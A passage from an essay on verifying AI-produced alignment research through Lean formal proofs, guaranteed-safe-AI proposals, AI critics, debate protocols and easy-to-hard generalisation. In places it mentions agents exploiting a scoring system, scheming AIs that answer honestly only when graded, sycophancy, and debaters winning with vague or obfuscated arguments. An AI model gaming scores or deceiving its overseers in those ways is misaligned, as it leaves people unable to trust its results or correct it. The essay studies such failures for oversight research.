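theorem double_is_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n + n) := ⟨n, rfl⟩
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that n + n is even for every natural number n. Lean's mathematical library defines a number a as even if a = r + r for some number r. The part after `:=` is the proof, which takes r to be n and uses `rfl` to assert that the equation then has identical sides. Lean substitutes n for r, confirms that the two sides are identical, and accepts the theorem.

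Long proofs consist of enormous numbers of small steps. People and AI systems use automatic routines to fill in most of them. These routines don't have to be simple or even correct, because they only produce a candidate proof. A small program called the kernel then checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. This makes Lean well suited to checking the output of a tool that produces convincing errors. The kernel rejects an argument with a gap, however elegant the argument is. It would have rejected the proofs that briefly fooled Abram Demski, which assumed what they were supposed to prove.

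Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes the largest demonstration so far of what this makes possible. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and in August 2026 a team of Claude agents spent eleven days turning the proof into about 13 million lines of Lean. The only mathematics that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human project to do the same thing, ran the standard checker on the code. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he was already 99.9 per cent sure that Wiles was right, so he learned little about the theorem. But the checker let him confirm a proof too long for anyone to read without having to trust the system that wrote it.

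People do have to trust the checking software. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault that made Lean appear to accept an absurdly short proof. If someone requested a small piece of a text at an impossibly distant position, Lean's logical definition returned an empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole text. These results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The fault was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers fixed it within days. Lean can also list the axioms a proof relies on, which are statements assumed without proof, and in this case the list included an extra axiom showing that the proof depended on the compiler.

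Reviewers should check that list every time. A tool trained to produce proofs that Lean accepts could stumble on a similar fault, much as Anthropic's agents stumbled on ways to exploit a scoring system. The Claude proof of Fermat's theorem relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and two independent checking programs accepted it.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Suppose somebody carelessly defined a number a as even if a = r for some number r. Every number would then count as even. Lean would accept a valid proof that 7 is even, because it checks whether a theorem follows from the definitions but cannot check whether the definitions match what people mean.

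The same thing can happen with a safety theorem. Imagine that a laboratory wants to prove that an AI system never runs a harmful command. A tool drafts a theorem about any command, with three assumptions about timing, in milliseconds:

- The monitor needs at least 10 to check a command: checked ≥ produced + 10
- The system waits for the check to finish: run ≥ checked
- The system responds quickly: run ≤ produced + 5

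Lean accepts the proof that the command does no harm, but the theorem's three assumptions contradict each other, though each sounds sensible on its own. The first two together imply that the system runs the command at least 10 milliseconds after producing it, while the third says that it runs the command within 5 milliseconds. No command can meet all three assumptions, so the theorem is true only because it applies to nothing. The same assumptions would also prove that every command does harm.

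Researchers can guard against this by asking the tool for an example that meets all the assumptions, and Lean can check the example too. Here the tool would fail to find one because the assumptions conflict. Most people would notice the conflict if they saw three assumptions side by side, but they could easily miss it among 300 in a dozen files.

Now suppose the laboratory corrects the third assumption to allow 50 milliseconds. Commands can then meet the assumptions, so the theorem is no longer empty. But the proof file defines harm as deleting a file, so the theorem shows only that the monitor blocks every command that deletes one. A command that overwrites every file with zeros deletes nothing, so it counts as harmless. Somebody has to read the definition and think of overwriting to find this problem, because asking for an example wouldn't expose it.

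An empty statement does less damage in the middle of a proof than in the final theorem. During the Fermat project, Claude noticed that one intermediate statement might be true for some values of a variable only because nothing met its assumptions. Such a statement can't support a false conclusion, since anyone using it must first prove that the assumptions hold. People therefore need to check only the final theorem and the definitions it depends on. Those definitions cover little more than addition, powers and whole numbers for Fermat's theorem, but they could run to hundreds of pages for a theorem about an AI system.

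A tool that looks for theorems it can prove will also tend to find flawed ones, because flawed theorems are often easier to prove. Suppose it drafts 1,000 safety theorems, of which 900 mean what people intended and 100 have a flaw like those above. It proves 5 per cent of the sound ones, or 45, and 60 per cent of the flawed ones, or 60. Lean correctly accepts all 105 proofs, but 57 per cent of the proved theorems are flawed, compared with 10 per cent of the drafts. In the Fermat project, other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. People could check statements in the same way in a tool period, and they should be especially suspicious of a safety theorem that is surprisingly easy to prove.

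### Proofs that no machine has checked

AI systems also write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and these can mislead experts. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five new problems from their own branch of optimisation, with one or two relevant papers for each. It nearly solved three. For one of the three, it disproved the researchers' conjecture and gave a valid alternative. Its proofs for the other two problems were wrong, but they looked plausible and even convincing until the researchers examined them in detail.

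Five problems are a small sample, and newer models are much better at mathematics. The more lasting lesson is that proofs are hard to check, even for experts. Feldman and Karbasi were briefly taken in while judging work in their own speciality, and they didn't test other models because checking the proofs took so much effort. OpenAI had a similar experience in February 2026, when it published attempts at ten research problems set by mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five of the attempts were probably right, but that another, which OpenAI had been confident about, was wrong.

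AI reviewers can help check proofs. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes Algorithmist, a system in which some AI agents design algorithms and prove things about them while others criticise the proofs over several rounds. Kulkarni found that the reviews made the proofs substantially more rigorous but, like human peer review, could not guarantee their correctness. The system also found a flaw in a proof that people published in 2020 about a method for releasing data without exposing individuals. Its counterexample involves only three items, so it is easy to check.

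### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* puts the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42 per cent, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it at about a third. Quartz (2026) reported that the ten results OpenAI had released two months earlier all had complete Lean proofs, so the larger release left much more of the checking to other people.

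The warning proved right within a day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error, which invalidated an argument in the first and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair the proofs. Accounts differ on who found the error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, whereas Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit.

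All three papers failed because they shared a faulty step, much as the ten safety papers would all fail if the theory behind them were false.

Independent checking since then has been slow and patchy. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some errors, possibly serious, in the proofs that Lean hasn't checked. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, mathematicians have little idea how reliable its proofs are in general. Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

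Even a manuscript with a Lean proof needs some care, because the Lean proof may differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) took the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and wrote a false proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to put their argument into Lean, it instead used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and produced a valid proof, which Lean accepted.

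Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In one lemma, the paper claims an estimate that needs information about four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean code needs five, so it proves a weaker version of the lemma. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

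A researcher who builds on a lemma from the paper may be relying on a statement that Lean never checked in that form. This hardly matters to someone who cares only about the final theorem. But people in alignment research will often want the intermediate results and the explanation more than the final theorem, so they should take what they use from the Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. People can still check a particular translation, just as they can prove that a particular program halts despite Turing's result.

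The supply of formal proofs is growing fast. In May 2026 Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, but Quanta Magazine describes the work as riddled with errors. By November, the start-up Axiom Math had formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, and reported finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Independent experts told the magazine they were satisfied with Axiom's work. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), AI agents have also resolved 147 of 492 open conjectures, at a cost of 50 dollars per conjecture. All of those conjectures were already in formal language, however, and most questions in alignment research are not.

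### Proving that an AI system is safe

The most ambitious use of formal methods would be to prove that an AI system won't cause harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of proposals for doing this. Each has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier can produce a strict proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

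Dalrymple and colleagues want formal proofs because test results may stop applying when conditions change. For example, other drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a case where theory improved safety. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better understanding of engineering reduced the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

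How much such a guarantee is worth depends on all three parts. Let ε be the proven limit on the chance that the system violates its specification in the world model. Let δ be the most by which the world model could underestimate that chance, and let η be the chance of a harm that the specification leaves out. Then:

chance of harm ≤ ε + δ + η

If ε is one in a million but δ and η are each 1 per cent, the upper limit on the chance of harm is just over 2 per cent. A stronger proof that made ε a thousand times smaller would barely change this figure.

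Critics think δ and η will stay large. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, nobody could gather accurate enough data about starting conditions to derive strong guarantees about real-world systems. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same objection about biology, arguing that the modelling some proposals need is far beyond current science. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves accept that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally.

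Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. Where possible, Dalrymple and colleagues want it to overestimate what could happen, as an engineer designs a bridge for more weight than it will carry. They also suggest using several specifications at once, so that one may cover a harm another omits. Supporters add that better AI will make the modelling and the proofs much easier.

Overestimating a danger works well when people can name it and put a limit on it. This is much harder for a system that talks to people. If the formal model allows that any message might persuade a reader to do something terrible, no system that sends messages will pass. If the model rules this out, the proof depends on an assumption about human psychology that nobody can prove. A tool could draft a better assumption, but judging it would be a fuzzy task, and people would again have to rely on their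 own review.

The 2026 advances in machine-written proofs mostly help with the verifier. They should make ε smaller and easier to obtain, but they do little to reduce δ or η. So I think the critics are right for now about guarantees for a general-purpose AI in the open world, but the case for proving narrower properties has become much stronger.

### Which alignment questions a proof can settle

Narrower properties can be proved for a good deal of useful software. A laboratory could prove that a program confining an AI system never opens a network connection, provided the hardware and operating system behave as assumed. It could also prove that its testing code keeps the training and test data separate. Chip designers already prove that individual parts, such as a division circuit, are correct, and rely on randomised tests for the whole chip.

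Proofs about neural networks themselves are much less advanced. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method turned what it had learned into ordinary code, and researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network had never seen. The speaker calls this a toy example. It also helped a great deal that everyone agrees on the definition of addition.

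Formal checking also suits the mathematical side of alignment theory, such as logical induction or theorems about when a debate between AI systems favours the truth. It could even check the arithmetic of an overall safety assessment. In the example of ten papers that share a doubtful theory, Lean could confirm the calculation but not the estimate that the theory has a 10 per cent chance of being false.

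In the case of the lie detector that responds to awkward phrasing, a laboratory could prove that the detector's code calculates the score correctly and that no test statement was in the training data. The detector would still fail on fluent falsehoods, even though both proofs were valid. To prove that it detects falsehood, the laboratory would need a formal definition of what it means for a model to represent a statement as false, and no such definition is generally accepted. The same problem affects claims that a model is honest, or that a method will still work on a much more capable system.

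Formal proof would work at least as well in a tool period as with agents for the questions it can settle, because a proof is only text and a tool can write one without acting in the world. The work would be slower, though. The agents in the Fermat project proved 29,511 theorems in eleven days by sending attempts to Lean and trying again when it rejected them. A person who passed 50 finished theorems a day between a tool and Lean would need 590 days for the same number. A laboratory could automate the exchange, but it would then have an AI agent, even if that agent could only write proofs. People who want a tool period would have to decide whether to allow that exception.

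## AI critics, debate and learning from easier tasks

Many questions in alignment research can't be settled by experiment or proof, such as whether a lie detector will work on a far more capable model that nobody has built. When an AI tool answers such a question, people can judge the answer itself or the process that produced it. Carlsmith compares this to deciding whether to believe a string theory textbook. A reader can work through the physics, or find out who wrote the book and how other physicists reviewed it.

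Most people mix the two. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing a story that good. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. A polished argument is likewise weaker evidence when it comes from a tool that can write one for any conclusion.

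### Critics that share the tool's errors

An AI critic reads a piece of work and lists its flaws. People can check each flaw it lists, so a critic can help even if nobody trusts it, but people learn much less when it reports no flaws. The AI reviewer in the study by Luo and colleagues missed far fewer flaws when it could read the logs and code, but a purely conceptual argument has no logs or code to read.

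The critic will often be the same model as the tool, or a closely related one, so it will tend to make the same mistakes. It can still help. In the earlier example, reviewers accepted 90 correct results and 180 mistaken ones. If people act on a criticism only after confirming it, and so lose no correct results, each mistaken result they reject because of the critic raises the share of accepted results that are correct.

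| Critic | Share of mistaken results it exposes | Mistaken results left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 180 | 33% |
| Makes different errors from the tool | 50% | 90 | 50% |
| Shares most of the tool's errors | 10% | 162 | 36% |
| Shares most of the tool's errors, and reviewers relax | 10% | 324 | 22% |

In the last row, reviewers assume the critic will catch most problems, and their own false acceptance rate doubles from 20 to 40 per cent. They would have done better with no critic. So a critic that shares the tool's blind spots is worth having, but only if people check as carefully as they would without it.

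### A debate about the lie detector

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a more structured use of criticism. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and narrow their disagreement step by step until a person can judge what remains. Developers reward the winner, hoping the truth will be easier to defend than a falsehood.

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its lie detector responds to falsehood or only to awkward phrasing. A debate might go like this:

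1. The first debater says it responds to falsehood, because it does well on new statements, does well on a second model, and catches false statements that are fluent.
2. The second debater challenges only the claim about fluent statements, since a detector of awkward phrasing could also pass the other two tests.
3. The first debater points to 60 fluent false statements, of which the detector caught 57.
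4. The second debater replies that the laboratory used those 60 statements to train the detector, so the result doesn't show that it would catch new ones.
5. The first debater denies this.
6. A person searches the training file, finds the 60 statements, and declares the second debater the winner.

The judge doesn't have to understand how the detector works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example in which an argument about a large, complicated piece of code comes down to which version of a software library a company uses.

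Judging one small point can be enough if the debaters are good at choosing it. If each claim rests on ten others, and the argument is five levels deep, there are 100,000 claims at the bottom. The debate reaches only one of them, but a skilled opponent will choose the weakest. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, compare this to Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best, even though it follows only one of the many possible sequences of moves.

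The debate in the example ended well because the judge could search a file. If the second debater had instead questioned whether a much more capable model would represent falsehood in the same way, the judge would have had nothing to look up. Bowkis and colleagues expect debates about safety to end in questions that experts may also disagree about, such as how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about whether the next system is scheming. Splitting up a hard question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often they are in alignment research.

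### Experiments on debate

The experiments that Buhl and colleagues reviewed in May 2025 give debate limited support. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. Most of these experiments used questions about long passages, and the debates were simple and shallow. When the debaters knew little or nothing that the judges didn't, debate had not yet improved the judges' accuracy.

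During a tool period, an AI tool may have been trained on far more alignment papers than its users have read, and debate could help the users find out what those papers show. But neither the tool nor its users will have observed a superintelligence, so the tool will have no passage to quote on that subject.

Earlier experiments used people in every role. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), had debaters argue about physics problems in front of judges. Debaters defending wrong answers found many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made a vague statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Under the new rules, an opponent could question a copy of that debater that didn't know which part of the argument the debate had moved on to. If the copy's answers didn't match the debater's, the judge would see the contradiction.

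### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The changes to the rules left one problem unsolved, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem. A debater could give a long argument that both sides knew must contain a mistake, though neither could say where.

RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long, illustrates how a debater can make a false argument whose flaw is hard to find. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A debater who says that it is prime could claim that it has no prime factor below a certain size and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always identify a false one could also factor the number. Splitting the range again leaves the opponent with the same problem.

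Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, because factors are well known to be hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. But they could apparently construct less obvious versions for every physics question they had been studying. The debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is, but only to keep choosing supporting claims that are probably true if the answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong.

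Spot checks hardly help when a long argument may contain a single false step. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge thinks it equally likely that exactly one is false and that none is. The judge checks 100 steps at random and finds nothing wrong. That would happen 90 per cent of the time even if there were a false step, so the chance that the argument is wrong falls only from 50 to 47 per cent.

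A judge who rejected every long argument would also reject good ones. If a judge is 99 per cent sure of each of 100 steps, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 37 per cent. In the physics debates, judges often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a small claim before the honest side could win. Barnes and Christiano thought that requirement was probably unreasonable.

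The problem can arise without dishonesty, so it also matters for tool AI. A tool that has learned to write persuasive arguments could produce a long one with a bad step. An experienced researcher who has seen many similar ideas fail might feel sure that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people should trust an argument only if it is short enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite several flaws.

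### Betting on where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed prover-estimator debate to deal with this problem. The prover breaks its argument into smaller claims. The estimator only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then chooses a claim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that claim broken down in the same way, until a person judges whether the last claim is true. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error, and gains more if the error was larger.

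Suppose a prover's argument needs ten claims to be true, and one is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator says that each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says the estimate is too low, it wins 0.1 points when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when the claim is false:

expected gain = 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover can't gain from hiding a flaw so well that it can't find the flaw either. The estimator can also rate the conclusion as almost certainly false, because it expects one of the ten claims to be false.

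An honest prover needs an argument that is stable. If each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be no more than ρ × ε, where a smaller ρ means a more robust argument. When all ten claims have to be true, ρ is 10. When a majority of ten true claims would be enough, ρ is only 2, because at least five would have to fail. If *d* is the number of levels below the main question, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that:

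average score of an honest prover ≥ 1 / ρ^(*d* + 1)

average score of any prover ≤ (share of questions it answers correctly) / ρ^(*d* + 1) + a small error

The first line holds for nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does, provided the prover can answer every smaller question that comes up. The second holds only if the estimator is good enough. Together they mean that a prover does best by answering correctly.

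Developers need roughly ρ^*d* debates before training gives a useful signal, where *d* is the number of levels. With five levels, that is about 32 debates if ρ is 2 and about 100,000 if ρ is 10. An argument in which every claim is essential would need about as many debates as there are claims at the bottom level, so debate would save nothing. The size of the estimator also grows very quickly with the number of claims in each round, *q*, because its formula includes 2^(3*q*), which is 512 for three claims and more than a billion for ten.

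When a correct argument is unstable, the method rejects it along with the incorrect ones. This is safer than accepting them all, but it could happen often. Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring a Lean proof for mathematical claims and using debate for the rest. Evidence from many sources should be more stable, unless the sources share an assumption. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, an unreviewed post, points out that the original paper's method for making arguments stable relied on independent evidence.

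The theorem is about averages, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict in any particular debate. It also shows only that a good estimator exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' procedure for constructing one needs the true answers, which nobody has, and they leave open whether ordinary training would find one.

The paper's first version is itself a small example of a convincing error. Its main theorem was wrong because of a mistake in how it defined stability. Three researchers found and corrected the mistake and became co-authors of the revised version, dated July 2026. The error was in a mathematical claim, where people agree on what counts as a mistake.

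### A safety case that relies on debate

Buhl and colleagues try to work out what else a laboratory would need before it could rely on debate. They imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman AI for research, including alignment research. One copy of the AI answers researchers' questions and can't run code. Another works as an agent in a sealed data centre, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

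The argument that this arrangement is safe has four main claims, each with a gap:

| Claim | What would still have to be shown |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the AI to debate as well as it can | It isn't avoiding good arguments that training would otherwise reinforce |
| An AI that debates well gives correct answers nearly all the time | The rules defeat obfuscated arguments, and judges have no serious shared bias |
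| It stays this accurate during use | The company keeps training it on new work often enough |
| The few remaining errors can't cause a disaster | Doing serious harm would take more bad actions than the AI can get away with |

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody could make a strong case this way with current techniques. The first gap matters most for an AI with aims of its own, so it should be smaller in a period of tool AI. The second gap remains, and a bias shared by all the judges could be a serious problem. Irving, who worked on both papers, gives automated safety research as a particular example of this, since people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme might work.

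Debaters could also exploit the way a debate divides up an argument by changing what a word means between branches. For example, "honest" might mean in one branch that a model never says what it represents as false, and in another that its answers are accurate. A judge who sees only one branch can't notice the change. Questioning a copy of the debater would help expose it, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include that step.

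The fourth claim is the hardest to apply to convincing errors. It assumes that a few mistakes are tolerable, but one mistaken result could lead a laboratory to build a dangerous system. Buhl and colleagues propose debating each finished paper several times and using it only if it passes every time. If a mistaken paper has a 20 per cent chance of passing each independent debate, its chance of passing five is about 0.03 per cent. But if one in ten mistaken papers contains a flaw that neither the debaters nor the judge can see, at least 10 per cent of mistaken papers will pass, however many debates the laboratory holds.

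### Training on questions people can grade

The other approach is to judge the process. Carlsmith suggests training an AI on easy physics problems and testing it on harder ones that people can still grade. If it does well, that is some evidence it will also do well on problems too hard for anyone to grade. Anthropic's weak-to-strong study belongs to the same line of research.

Carlsmith is aiming only for an AI as good as the best human experts, so people wouldn't need to evaluate work far beyond what a person could produce. He would first automate research that experiments can check, then use the automated labour to run a huge number of tests of how AI systems behave on new kinds of question. He thinks these tests could be extremely informative as long as the AI isn't scheming.

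John Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubt that training can get people this far. If people don't know how to solve the alignment problem, an AI that learns from their judgements may repeat their mistakes more convincingly. Josh Clymer calls this objection "garbage-in, garbage-out" in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025). He answers that people can train such an AI without having correct beliefs themselves, as long as they can recognise good ways of improving beliefs, such as noticing an important uncertainty or changing one's mind when the evidence changes.

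Developers would grade the AI on its reasoning, using questions on which the graders have no strong opinions. For instance, Clymer would ask how a student loan policy affects university enrolment, but not whether guns should be legal. Developers would train several AI advisers in slightly different ways and have them research important questions and debate each other. To check whether the training had worked, they could withhold everything written after 2020 and see whether the advisers made unusually good forecasts or rediscovered the main results of alignment research from the next five years.

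Clymer doesn't expect this to work automatically. He thinks an AI could easily turn out to be extremely sycophantic, and an AI that wanted approval would seem to seek the truth only as long as doing so won approval. He also requires only that the AI do better than people would by themselves, which leaves room for some bias.

A commenter replied that Clymer had underestimated how subtle the flaws in slop can be, and that correcting a language model's mathematics seemed to take longer than doing it from scratch. Clymer answered that an AI trained to look for subtle mistakes should find them, to the extent that people can identify the subtle mistakes it makes. That condition is a significant concession, because if graders never notice a certain kind of mistake, they can't reward the AI for catching it. The AI would have to learn to catch such mistakes from training on other kinds.

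Bowkis and colleagues state the difficulty more generally, in terms of a true task and an easier substitute. The true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the substitute might be the similar-looking task of predicting the results of existing honesty tests. An AI that does well on the substitute may have learned a lot about how models behave or, if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, only how models behave in those tests. Measuring how well the skill carries over requires grading the true task, and people need the substitute because they can't do that reliably.

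Success on easier tasks is still some evidence that a skill will carry over to harder ones. Suppose researchers find ten subjects in which experts can grade both easy and hard questions, and the skill carries over in all ten. If they began with no idea how often this happens, a standard rule of probability puts the chance that it will happen in an eleventh subject at 11 in 12, provided the eleventh is like the others. But the most important alignment questions differ from those ten subjects because nobody can grade them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either develop a theory that predicts when skills carry over or get better at grading the true task, which is the aim of methods such as debate.

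### Tests with known answers

Researchers can at least test how well these methods work on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose two sources of such questions.

The first is work that experts can judge and novices can't. Suppose experts collect 50 mistaken results in their field. Novices working alone accept 25 of them, and novices who watch a debate about each one accept 10. Debate has then reduced their false acceptance rate from 50 to 20 per cent, which would be impressive for an experiment, but the novices would still be accepting one mistaken result in five. The debaters should also be trained as a laboratory would really train them, because rewarding a model for persuading people can make its wrong answers more convincing.

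The second source is research that people finished after the AI's training data ended. Researchers could give the AI the notes, code and meeting records from the first half of a project and compare its continuation with what the human team did next. They could also ask people from outside the field to reach the right answer with the AI's help, and vary how the people and the AI work together. Carlsmith proposes a similar test using recent results in string theory and physicists who specialise in other areas. He has doubts about how far such help can go, because a large team of untrained online workers probably could not judge new work in string theory, however many debates they listened to.

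A new model's training data may include most of the finished projects, so Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older, weaker models for some of these tests. With any model, the tests are still biased toward questions people can answer, because they use only finished projects with known answers. A method that does well on a hundred of these projects could still fail on questions nobody has been able to answer.

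Carlsmith's idea of planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments partly avoids this bias. The researchers know which step they changed, so nobody has to know the answer to the question itself. They could do the same with arguments about superintelligence. This has the usual limits of planted errors, but it is closer to the real task than a physics problem.

### Using these methods without agents

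Critics and debaters only need to read and write, so both can work as tool AI. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a FAR.AI talk, hopes that with debate, people will rely on an answer only when someone fully understands why it is correct. They would then be using the model as a tool rather than deferring to it.

Training a system to win debates gives it a lot of practice at persuading people, which may be undesirable in a tool. A laboratory could avoid this by asking two copies of an ordinary model to argue, but then the theorem about prover-estimator debate would not apply, because it covers debaters that training has brought close to their best strategies. According to Buhl and colleagues, even the copy that only answers questions needs its own safety argument, which should cover misleading advice and the risk that researchers rely on the AI so much that their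 own work gets worse.

Testing on easier questions benefits the most from a period of tool AI. A scheming AI could answer honestly when people were able to grade its answers and mislead them when they weren't, which would make its record useless. A tool has no such plan, so its record is better evidence about the answers people can't grade. Collecting that record doesn't require an agent, since a short program can send a tool 100,000 questions and save the answers. Clymer's advisers would be harder to reproduce with a passive tool, because he expects them to do the equivalent of many months of research before they answer, and people would have to do most of that research themselves.
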